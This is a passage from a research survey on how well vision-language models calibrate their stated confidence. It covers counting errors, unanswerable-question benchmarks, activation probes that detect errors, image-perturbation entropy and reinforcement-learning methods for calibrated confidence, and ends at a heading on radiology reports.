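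GPT-4V had the lowest calibration error on both sets of questions, and on the hard set it also declined to answer far more often than the other two models. Borszukovszki and colleagues left declined questions out of the scores, so a model that declines the hardest questions is scored only on the easier ones. Models were more likely to detect heavy blur and decline than to detect noise, which they sometimes misidentified as a pointillist painting.

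The counting results were the worst. In most conditions, the 95% intervals contained the true count less than 25% of the time, or for at most three of the 13 questions. Borszukovszki and colleagues observed that the models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but the intervals around them were too narrow to include the true count. They don't report how close the guesses were. If the observation holds, a model that guesses 36 for a flock of 38 and gives a range of 35 to 37 mainly needs to learn how wide to make its ranges, which may be easier than learning to count better.

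The models almost never declined to count, either. Each received 208 counting queries. GPT-4V declined nine, Gemini two and Claude none. One of the 13 questions has no answer, because it asks how many bamboo trees are in a picture that doesn't show the trunks. That question accounts for 16 of the 208 queries, more than any model declined in total.

Borszukovszki and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence could come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training would favour confident wording. They did not test this explanation.

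### Counting what a box hides

An image can be unambiguous even when some objects are hidden. In *CAPTURE* (2025), Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues covered part of a regular arrangement, such as a grid of cups, with a black box and asked for the total, assuming the pattern continued. A person can work out how many cups are hidden because they follow a pattern, unlike the birds behind the oak, so declining to answer would be a mistake. On a sample of real photographs, people made an average error of 3.8%, against 26.8% for four models that are now old (GPT-4o, InternVL2, Molmo and Qwen2-VL).

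The researchers measured confidence only for Qwen2-VL, in two ways. They asked the model how confident it was, and they sampled 20 answers and took the share that gave the most common count. Both measures tended to be lower when the count was further from the truth, especially on real photographs. But both had exceptions when a box hid some of the objects, and the researchers conclude that the model can be overconfident in such cases. Their charts plot confidence against the size of the error, so readers can't tell from them whether the confidence is calibrated.

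Agreement between samples can mislead when the answer is a count. Pothiraj and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, while InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL gave 5 and 10 too often. This bias could make samples agree whatever the picture shows.

### Models that reason with the image

Xuan and colleagues tested a newer and wider range of models in 2025. Each model reasoned step by step, gave an answer and then stated its confidence as a percentage. The table shows some of their results on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects, and MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about diagrams and other pictures. Calibration error here is on a scale from 0 to 1.

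| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro calibration error | MathVista accuracy | MathVista calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 49.9% | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 45.5% | 0.418 |

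OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use the image itself while reasoning, whereas o1 reasons mainly in text. GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models are general instruction-following models. A more accurate model has less room for overconfidence, which could explain some of the differences in calibration on MMMU-Pro. Accuracy can't explain the differences on MathVista, where all six models score within five points of one another. On that benchmark, o3 is clearly the best calibrated, though its calibration error of 0.242 is still large. The error of o4-mini is only 0.03 lower than that of the small Qwen model.

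Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with the image improves calibration. Their MMMU-Pro results support this: o3 and o1 have similar accuracy, but o3's calibration error is about a fifth of o1's. However, o3 and o4-mini are the only models in the study that reason with the image, and both come from OpenAI, which has not published enough about their training to show what else changed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain why the two models do better.

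Another of their experiments isolates the effect of vision by giving models the same problem as an image and as text, for example a mathematical function drawn as a graph or written as an equation. On the mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had a calibration error of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with images. It solved 60% of the image versions, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 96%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.007 with text to 0.111 with images, while o3's was nearly the same, at 0.075 and 0.088. Good calibration on text is therefore poor evidence of good calibration on images.

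Printing the whole question inside the image also reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, even for o3 and o4-mini. The instruction-following models had calibration errors above 0.4.

### Better prompts and corrections afterwards

Since perception seemed to be the weak point, Xuan and colleagues designed a two-stage prompt that handles it separately. The model first describes the image in detail and states its confidence in what it sees. It then answers the question and gives a final confidence that takes the earlier one into account. They compared this prompt with two other methods. In Top-K, the model lists several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the one with the highest confidence is used. In self-reflection, the model answers the question and is then asked separately for its confidence.

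| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL 7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL 7B calibration error | Qwen2.5-VL 72B accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL 72B calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 47.7% | 0.467 | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Top-K | 49.6% | 0.462 | 51.1% | 0.447 |
| Self-reflection | 47.7% | 0.436 | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| Two-stage prompt | 49.2% | 0.424 | 57.0% | 0.365 |

The two-stage prompt had the lowest calibration error overall for both models, but most of the error remained. Some of the improvement may come from more accurate answers rather than lower confidence. For the larger model, accuracy rose by 3.3 points and calibration error fell by 6.6. If the model was overconfident throughout, the higher accuracy accounts for half of that fall. On the image versions of the same problems, o3 had a calibration error of 0.037 with an ordinary prompt.

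Results were similar for medical images. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families on questions about medical scans. They asked for confidence plainly, after step-by-step reasoning, with a penalty-based prompt, in words, in two stages and with Top-K. No strategy reliably improved calibration, and most made no difference or made it worse. Top-K was a partial exception because it lowered the average calibration error on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.356 in the mid-sized models (7 to 8 billion parameters). Larger models were no more reliably calibrated than smaller ones, although the study measured this by agreement across 20 samples, not by stated confidence.

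Correcting the model's stated confidence afterwards worked much better. One such method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong, then uses the curve to correct each new stated confidence. If answers given at 95% turn out to be right 55% of the time, it moves 95% to about 55%. Byun and colleagues fitted the curve on some answers and tested it on others. For the mid-sized models, the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions, and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions. A stricter version of the measure, which puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, fell less on the open-ended questions, from 0.418 to 0.100.

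But Platt scaling can't change how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. For stated confidence on closed questions, AUROC was 0.600 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.558 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 0.522 for InternVL3-8B, where 0.5 is chance. With rankings this poor, the corrected percentages are well calibrated but nearly the same for every answer, so they are very little help to a clinician deciding which answers to check.

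To improve the ordering, Byun and colleagues combined the stated confidence with a score for how likely the answer was to be a hallucination. They computed the score from ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy. On open-ended questions, this raised AUROC from 0.710 to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.614 to 0.742 for InternVL3-8B. The gain was inconsistent on closed questions, and the method requires 20 extra answers for each question.

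Anyone who trains a model to state its confidence should therefore compare the result with the original model plus Platt scaling, a fitted curve that takes almost no compute. Training with a reward is worthwhile if it also improves the ordering of the confidence scores or changes what the model writes. Platt scaling only adjusts a stated confidence score, so it can't remove an invented umbrella from a description, and most descriptions don't contain a score to adjust.

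### Questions that the evidence cannot settle

The questions behind these scores mostly have a right answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tests whether models notice when a question has none. Its benchmark, MM-AQA, contains 2,079 questions, of which slightly fewer than half are unanswerable. The researchers made the unanswerable ones by altering answerable questions from two existing sets, one about images in science, medicine and engineering and the other about long documents. They masked or blurred images, hid pages, changed numbers, added contradictory captions or rewrote the question to ask for something the evidence doesn't contain.

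The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B under two kinds of prompt. The standard prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know" but did not press it to. The strong prompt stated consequences for wrong answers. In a variant of the standard prompt, the model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any answer rated 3 or lower as declining. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

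| Model and question set | Standard prompt | Standard prompt, low confidence counted as declining | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, images | 4.9% | 39.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, images | 1.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, images | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% | 52.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, documents | 3.6% | 13.6% | 37.9% |

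Under the standard prompt, the models answered nearly all of the unanswerable image questions. GPT-5 declined about 5% of them, but when it also had to rate its confidence, it declined or gave a low rating for 39%. The rates that Madhusudhan and colleagues report imply that the equivalent figure for answerable image questions was only about 14%. GPT-5's ratings therefore reflected some information about which questions lacked an answer, not just general caution, but users received almost none of that information unless the prompt included an instruction to rate confidence.

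However, the ratings are a rough guide. The researchers chose the cut-off of 3 after trying every possible value on the same questions, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions. In a separate comparison, the best cut-off for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1 on the image questions and 4 on the documents, so a rule for when to trust an answer would not carry over from one set to the other.

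The strong prompt made models decline more often, but it also modestly lowered the share of answerable image questions they answered correctly, from 68.3% to 61.8% for GPT-5 and from 60.7% to 59.7% for Claude. Every model still answered most of the unanswerable image questions. When a second model call checked each answer and overruled it where the evidence looked insufficient, Claude declined up to 92% of the unanswerable questions. But Claude then answered only 39% of the answerable image questions correctly, because the checker also rejected many good answers.

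The results also depended on how the evidence had been altered. Madhusudhan and colleagues broke them down by type of alteration for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning.

| Alteration | Share declined |
|---|---|
| Documents: evidence masked or pages hidden | 86.4% |
| Documents: numbers changed or tables distorted | 71.4% |
| Documents: question about a time the document doesn't cover | 64.8% |
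| Documents: contradictory captions or units | 37.6% |
| Images: question asks for unavailable information | 78.5% |
| Images: contradictions or several valid readings | 45.8% |
| Images: blurred, darkened or partly covered | 43.3% |
| Images: partly masked or tightly cropped | 26.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, models decline to answer when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. This fits the document results but not the image results. Claude declined least often when a mask or a crop had removed part of the picture, although the evidence for the answer was absent then too. The researchers' fuller explanation fits better. They think models decline when the problem is obvious from the form of the input, such as a missing page or a question about something that doesn't exist. When much of the picture remains, models tend to answer from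 what is left.

The case of the oak in front of the flock is more like the masked image than the missing page, because the picture looks complete, the question is sensible, and there are 31 birds to count. If Claude's results carry over, models are least likely to mention this kind of ambiguity. The image categories contain only 48 to 80 questions each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 26% and 79% is too wide to be due to chance.

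The researchers' method of checking questions may also have made the benchmark easier. They had two vision-language models examine each altered question and rejected it if both could answer it with a justification. This removes questions that are still answerable, as intended. It could also remove unanswerable ones that models tend to answer convincingly anyway, since the checking models came from the same family as those under test. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the questions to guard against this.

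### Doubt that appears only on request

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and none of these studies includes a model from 2026. Calibration differed so much between o1 and o3 that the exact figures may not hold for current models. The effect of the prompt is a more general problem because it concerns what the tests measure.

Each calibration score compares correctness with a confidence number that the researchers asked the model to give. People who ask for a description of a photograph usually do not ask for one. The standard prompt in MM-AQA is closer to ordinary use, and models given that prompt showed very little doubt. But it still asks for a short answer to one question, and Madhusudhan and colleagues detect when a model declines to answer by searching its reply for set phrases. A reply of "perhaps 35, though the tree hides some" could count as an ordinary answer if it contained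 none of those phrases.

In a free description, the model also chooses which claims to make. It might leave out the number of birds, or it might hedge about the church, which it has identified correctly, and state without a hedge that there are 25 birds in open sky. Tests that ask for a percentage can't distinguish a model that hedges in the right places unprompted from one that gives well-calibrated percentages on request but never volunteers a doubt. To tell them apart, researchers would have to collect descriptions using prompts that don't mention confidence, check each claim against the image, and record which of the false claims were hedged.

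## Tests of internal signals: whether models register doubt they do not state

In MM-AQA, GPT-5's confidence ratings gave some information about which questions to decline that its ordinary answers did not. How much unstated information a model has limits what a reward can achieve. If the model's internal state differs between its correct and incorrect counts, training can tie its stated confidence to that difference. Otherwise, a reward can only teach general caution, such as writing "60%" after every claim.

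Researchers use probes to look for doubt that a model registers but does not state. A vision-language model passes the image and the question through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every piece of the input into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as how many objects the picture contains. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. If the probe does well on new images, the activations contain that information in some form.

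### Counts and counting errors

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, probed InternVL2-1B, InternVL2-4B, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B while the models counted one to nine objects. They drew four sets of 1,170 pictures, each showing separate circles, squares or triangles on a white background. The sets differed in whether colour and shape varied within a picture. They also used CountBench, a set of real-world images, but left out any with more than nine objects.

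At every layer, the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and trained separate probes to predict the true count, the count the model would state, and whether the stated count would be wrong. For both counts, all but the simplest type of probe generally had F1 scores above 80%, where F1 balances false alarms against misses. The scores were close to perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. The true-count probes did well even though the models often answered wrongly. InternVL2-1B, for example, stated the right count for only 24% to 30% of the drawn pictures.

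The true count became readable in earlier layers, while the stated count was easiest to read near the last layers. The two kinds of probe also used largely different directions in the activations. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that models often encode the correct count but don't carry it through to the answer. The difference in directions is weak evidence by itself, because two probes trained for the same task can also use different directions.

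The error probes had nearly perfect F1 scores on the InternVL2 models and lower ones on the Qwen models, which made fewer errors for the probes to learn from. But models miscount crowded pictures more often, so a probe can score well by recognising crowded pictures, without detecting anything about the particular answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues think this explains the high scores of the error probes they trained on the vision encoder, the part of the model that first converts the image into numbers. The same shortcut may help probes on later layers. It could still help calibration somewhat, because a model could state lower confidence for crowded pictures, but it would not help the model tell which of two equally crowded pictures it had miscounted.

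The researchers then used the error probe to decide when to ask again. If the probe put the chance of an error at 50% or more, they showed the model its count, told it the count was definitely wrong and asked for the correct one. This raised accuracy on the drawn pictures by 5.3 points on average. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on pictures with mixed colours and shapes. The table gives accuracy on CountBench, where the random selection contained as many pictures as the probe had flagged.

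| Model | First answer | Random selection asked again | Flagged pictures asked again | All pictures asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 40.2% | 46.8% | 47.0% | 49.2% |
| InternVL2-4B | 51.3% | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 72.9% | 73.7% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.9% | 81.1% | 88.6% | 89.0% |

For three of the four models, asking again about the flagged pictures gave a much larger gain than asking again about a random selection, so the probe was picking out wrong answers. But asking again about every picture worked about as well, matching or beating the probe in eight of the 20 combinations of model and picture set. The probe's clearest advantage in accuracy was with InternVL2-1B on the drawn pictures, where repeating every question often made the answers worse.

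Qwen3-VL-8B reached 89.0% in the last column even though the researchers had told it that every one of its counts was wrong. To do so, it must have kept at least 86% of its correct counts and fixed at least 45% of its wrong ones. The model may have had some information about which counts to keep, or its second count may have been more accurate than its first, which would require no such information.

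A simpler trigger, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible answers, worked less well. This trigger lowered InternVL2-1B's accuracy on two of the four drawn sets, while the probe raised accuracy on all four. In this test, the activations held more information about errors than the output probabilities did.

A similar gap appears in video. Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, asked seven open models how many times an action was repeated in a clip. When the true count was between 14 and 20, the best model's answer was within one of it 22.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a specialist counting program. A probe on the final layer of the strongest models recovered the count much more accurately than the models stated it. A model computes its next word from these activations, so information about the count was still available at the last step. The models' answers clustered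 on a few numbers, as GPT-4o's and InternVL2's did when a box hid part of a pattern.

Some of the information may be missing from the vision encoder's output. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check this, using pictures of black stones on a grid. A probe decides for each position whether the encoder's output shows a stone there, and the researchers add up the stones it finds. The gap between this total and the true count measures errors of vision, and the gap between the total and the model's stated count measures errors made later. If a similar probe found all 31 birds in open sky but the model wrote "25", the model would need to report the count it already has. If the probe found only 25, the error would be one of vision, and the model would need some other sign that it had missed birds.

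### Predicting whether an answer is right

Other probes detect a more general sign of error. Khanmohammadi and colleagues noted that a model can answer correctly without using the image, since "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of any banana. They therefore recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt twice, once with the real image and once with a black rectangle of the same size. They trained a probe, called BICR, on the real-image activations to predict whether the model's answer was right. For questions the model got right, they penalised the probe unless its confidence was clearly higher with the image than with the black rectangle. Once trained, the probe needs only the real image and gives its estimate before the model begins its answer.

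The probe learned from 20,000 questions about general images. The researchers tested it on about 30,500 other questions, including some about medical scans and financial charts. These are the averages for five open models:

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about its own answer | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| Probe trained without the black rectangle | 0.766 | 0.093 |
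| BICR | 0.786 | 0.071 |

The calibration errors aren't a fair comparison, because the probes were trained on labelled answers. Platt scaling on the same answers would probably have lowered the error of the stated confidence too, but not raised its AUROC. The gap in AUROC therefore shows that the activations contain information that the stated confidence leaves out. Most of the improvement in AUROC comes from using a probe at all, and the comparison with the black rectangle adds only 0.02. Nearly all the test questions call for short answers and only 60 are open-ended, so the results are weak evidence about whole descriptions.

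Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025), in *HARMONY*, gave a small trained model the words of the question and answer, the vision-language model's activations for both, and the probability it had assigned to each word or piece of a word in the answer. They tested it on four older models (LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL). On A-OKVQA, whose questions require general knowledge as well as the image, HARMONY's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for the models' evaluations of their own answers. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, HARMONY reached 0.87 to 0.89. Many VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photograph, so some of this may come from recognising bad photographs.

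The researchers removed inputs one at a time for LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA. The words alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Adding the probabilities raised it to 0.802, adding the activations instead gave 0.807, and using all three gave 0.837. Much of the useful information was therefore already in the probabilities from which the model chose its words. For LLaVA-7B, the activations from layer 16 of 32 worked best, and those from the last layer gave an AUROC 0.03 lower. HARMONY's scores fell as the researchers mixed in questions from a dataset it had not trained on. A model that learned to report this kind of signal might report it less accurately on unfamiliar images.

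### Uncertainty that resampling misses

Researchers can look for hidden doubt without examining a model's internals. The usual method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. But a model may answer "pouch" every time when the correct answer is "bag", as in the earlier picture example. Ta and colleagues argue that sampling varies only the choice of words, while the model's internal representation of the image stays the same. If that representation strongly favours "pouch", resampling will rarely produce anything else.

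Their alternative, Visual Semantic Entropy, changes the image slightly and keeps the question fixed:

1. The model answers the question once about the original image, always taking the most probable word. This is the answer to be checked.
2. The researchers make ten copies of the image with a little random noise and sample one answer for each.
3. A language model groups the ten answers by meaning, so that differences in wording alone don't count as doubt. The most central answer in each group represents it.
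4. The uncertainty score is the average distance in meaning between the representatives of two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size.

In symbols, if group *k* has a share *w* of the answers and representative *p*, the score is

u = Σ w<sub>k</sub> w<sub>j</sub> d(p<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>j</sub>), summed over all ordered pairs of different groups

If seven of ten answers mean "pouch", three mean "bag" and the distance between the two meanings is 0.5, the score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21. If all ten mean "pouch", the score is zero. The researchers keep the wording of the question fixed because rephrasing it changed the answers more than altering the image did. If they had varied the wording too, the score would mostly have measured sensitivity to wording.

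To test their explanation, they took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and measured how sharply its representation of each image pointed to particular words. Ordinary semantic entropy was high where the representation was vague and low where it was sharp, although all the answers were wrong. Adding noise to the images raised the entropy in the sharp cases. The increase also appeared for Gemma3 and on a second dataset, but it was not statistically significant in one of the four combinations of model and dataset.

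The method ranked wrong answers above right ones better than stated confidence or ordinary resampling did for all five models on A-OKVQA, as these AUROCs show:

| Model | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.580 | 0.622 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.700 | 0.746 | 0.798 |
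| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.792 |

These figures concern errors in general, not ambiguity. Ta and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 on VILP, a dataset they describe as visually ambiguous. However, its pictures contradict what the questions lead one to expect, so many of the errors would count as misperceptions under this report's definition. The AUROCs were only 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.665 for Gemma3, and ordinary semantic entropy did almost as well for Gemma3, at 0.660.

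The noise may also reveal general instability, not just doubt about the relevant part of the picture. The AUROC was 0.791 when the researchers added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answer, and 0.752 when they added it everywhere else. They take this as evidence that the method responds to meaningful parts of the image, but the difference is small.

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores on VizWiz photographs for which people had recorded why answers might disagree. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary semantic entropy separated photographs with visual problems from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.85, which is good for a method expected to miss visual doubt. But the problems were mostly blur, poor lighting and hidden objects, and a sharp picture that supports two readings may be harder to detect.

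BICR reached 0.90 on the same photographs but only 0.54 where the question didn't fit the image. Most of those questions could refer to more than one thing in the picture, so a probe for errors can miss this kind of ambiguity almost completely.

Wang and colleagues also found that answer length sometimes identified photographs with visual problems better than the uncertainty score did. For Gemma 4 12B, length alone separated these photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. This is probably because the model declined to answer 71% of the questions about the problem photographs and only 3% of the others. Such openly stated doubt can be detected without a probe. When the researchers told four models to answer briefly, the models declined 11% to 43% of the questions about problem photographs, down from 27% to 71%. Tests that ask for short answers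 may therefore understate how often models express doubt.

*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) estimates the ambiguity of the input from the model's representations of the image and the text, and the model's own uncertainty from how much its sampled answers vary. It combines the two estimates into one number, so the user can't tell whether the doubt comes from the image or from the model.

### Whether a model can use what a probe finds

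Unlike the model, a probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples of the exact task. HARMONY needed about 2,000 of them just to match a simple average of the answer's word probabilities. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it when it writes. Khoshnoodi and Bargal make the same reservation about their own results.

El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether the directions learned by the probe affect InternVL2-1B's answers. While the model counted, they pushed its activations along these directions, away from the count it had first stated and towards the true one. On pictures with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46%. Pushes in random directions did not help, so the probe's directions do affect what the model writes.

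However, the researchers had to know the true count to choose each push. Pushing towards "six" may make the model write "six" more often without showing that the model could have worked out for itself that six was right. The pushes also changed the count, not the model's confidence in it.

For a closer test, researchers could train the error probe on one set of pictures, then shift the model's activations on new pictures towards or away from "this answer will be wrong" while the model states its confidence. If the confidence changes, and random shifts of the same size don't change it, the model already uses that signal when it reports confidence. If the confidence stays the same, the model doesn't use the signal yet, though training might still teach it to.

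Testing whether training can do so requires a second experiment. Researchers would measure the AUROC of the model's stated confidence and of a probe, train the model with a reward for calibrated confidence, and measure both again on new pictures. They would have to compare pictures with similar numbers of objects, so that the model couldn't raise its AUROC just by stating lower confidence for crowded scenes. If the stated confidence became less extreme but its AUROC stayed the same, the model would have learned only to be more cautious in general. If its AUROC rose to the level of the original probe, the model would have learned to report a signal it already had. If a new probe on the trained model also did much better than the original, the training would have added information about errors as well as teaching the model to report it.

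## Training experiments: confidence scores for answers and report sentences

A model's activations often contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to make the confidence score the model writes reflect more of that information. They mostly base their rewards on the Brier score or the logarithmic score. Depending on the group, the confidence refers to an answer, a whole report, a single sentence or the model's reading of the image.

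### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A single confidence score doesn't show whether a model misread the image or reasoned badly from it, so Xiao and colleagues designed VL-Calibration to score the two steps separately. The model describes the image, reasons from the description and gives an answer. It also rates its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence, each from 0 to 10. The training program divides the ratings by 10 and takes their harmonic mean:

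overall confidence = 2vr ÷ (v + r)

The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the visual confidence v and the reasoning confidence r. If v is 0.9 and r is 0.4, it is 0.55, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary average. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, which makes sense because good reasoning seldom makes up for misreading the image. Swapping the two values also gives 0.55, but the user can see from the separate scores which step is weak.

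The training questions have reference answers, so a Brier-based reward can score the overall confidence, as in RLCR. But nobody has marked the model's descriptions right or wrong, so there are no labels to score the visual confidence against. Xiao and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 3 Pro mark the descriptions would cost $43,200 per training run. They looked for a signal in the model's own probabilities instead.

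### Estimating visual certainty without labels

Their estimate rests on two ideas. If a description really depends on the image, hiding most of the image should change the probabilities of its words. And if the model is sure what it sees, it should put most of its probability on one word at each step. The program therefore does the following:

1. It records the model's probabilities for each next word of the description, given the original image.
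2. It hides a random 80% of the image and records the probabilities again for the same description.
3. It measures the change at each word by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is a word's probability with the full image and Q its probability with the masked one.
4. It measures how spread out the original probabilities are by their entropy, −Σ P ln P.
5. It averages both measures over the description and takes ln(KL divergence) − ln(entropy) as the visual certainty.

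Suppose that when the model writes the number of birds in open sky, it gives "31" a probability of 80% and "30" a probability of 20%. With most of the image hidden, it gives each 50%. The KL divergence is 0.19 and the entropy is 0.50, so this word alone would have a visual certainty of −0.95.

Suppose the model has miscounted and gives 98% to "25" and 2% to "26", and the probabilities again fall to 50% each when most of the image is hidden. The KL divergence is 0.60 and the entropy is 0.10, which gives a visual certainty of 1.80. The confident miscount scores far higher than the correct but less confident count, because the estimate measures whether the image influenced the model and whether the model settled on a word, not whether the word is correct.

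Xiao and colleagues checked how often this matters by having Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 captions from the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B. Visual certainty separated correct captions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which means it ranked the incorrect caption higher in about a quarter of pairs containing one of each. It still did better than the alternatives they tried, including agreement among repeated answers.

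The program then rescales the visual certainty to a target s between 0 and 1. A description of average certainty for its training batch gets 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation above average gets 0.73. The full reward, apart from an adjustment to individual words, is

R = z − 2(c − z)² − 0.4(v − s)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the overall confidence.

Because s is relative to the batch, the average target is around 0.5 whether the model reads nearly all of the images correctly or nearly none. Training therefore doesn't make the visual confidence a probability that the model read the image correctly. The target for visual confidence can also conflict with the one for overall confidence. If an answer is 95% likely to be right and s is 0.5, the ratings with the best expected reward are 8 for vision and 10 for reasoning, which combine to 0.89. This slightly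 understates the model's confidence in the answer, while the vision rating is still well above its target.

### Results on visual questions

Xiao and colleagues trained models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on 13 benchmarks, many of them about mathematical diagrams. They also trained the same models with RLCR, the strongest of the earlier methods they tried. The table gives averages over the benchmarks.

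| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, as released | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as released | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, RLCR | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

Platt scaling could have lowered the released models' calibration error, but it would have left their AUROC close to chance, whereas training raised it. RLCR alone accounts for most of the gain. The main evidence for the visual score is the further rise in AUROC, from 0.694 to 0.763 for the smaller model, since Platt scaling might also have removed much of the calibration error that remained after RLCR.

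One benchmark, based on the CLEVR family of computer-drawn scenes, tests counting. The released 4B model answered 92% of these questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.517. Its confidence matched its accuracy on average but gave almost no indication of which counts were wrong. VL-Calibration raised the AUROC to 0.797, a clear improvement for a user deciding which counts to check, even though calibration error rose slightly to 0.035.

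To see which parts of the method mattered, Xiao and colleagues added them to RLCR one at a time on the 4B model.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from KL divergence only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
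| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, with word-level adjustment | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for two scores helped only once the visual score had its own target. Combining entropy with KL divergence improved AUROC and accuracy but not calibration error. The combination also kept training stable, whereas the model's word choices became too uniform with entropy alone and too scattered with KL divergence alone.

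The word-level adjustment applies when an answer scores below its group's average. Ordinary GRPO would discourage every word of such an answer equally, but VL-Calibration discourages the visually uncertain words in the description up to 10% more and the visually certain ones up to 10% less. The improvement is surprisingly large for such a small change. The researchers tested significance by sampling answers five times from the trained model, which doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

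Training with a poor visual target can give worse results than training without one. When the researchers hid only 20% of the image instead of 80%, accuracy fell to 65.0% and calibration error rose to 0.188, both worse than with RLCR. Blurring the image or adding noise worked nearly as well as hiding 80% of it. Cropping it to the centre worked less well because the main objects often stayed visible.

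The trained 4B model's average confidence on a set of mathematics questions also fell from 0.834 to 0.218 when the researchers removed the images. Without the images, the average was 0.532 after RLCR and 0.698 for the released model. But a missing image is an obvious problem, and models already decline to answer more readily when the problem is obvious. The test doesn't show whether the model would lower its confidence for a photograph that looks complete but has part of a flock hidden behind leaves.

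The model also still misperceived some images. When Xiao and colleagues inspected 1,000 answers by hand, most wrong answers with relatively high confidence came from details the model had invented or misread. A target based on the model's own certainty would be expected to miss such errors.

### Confidence in radiology reports

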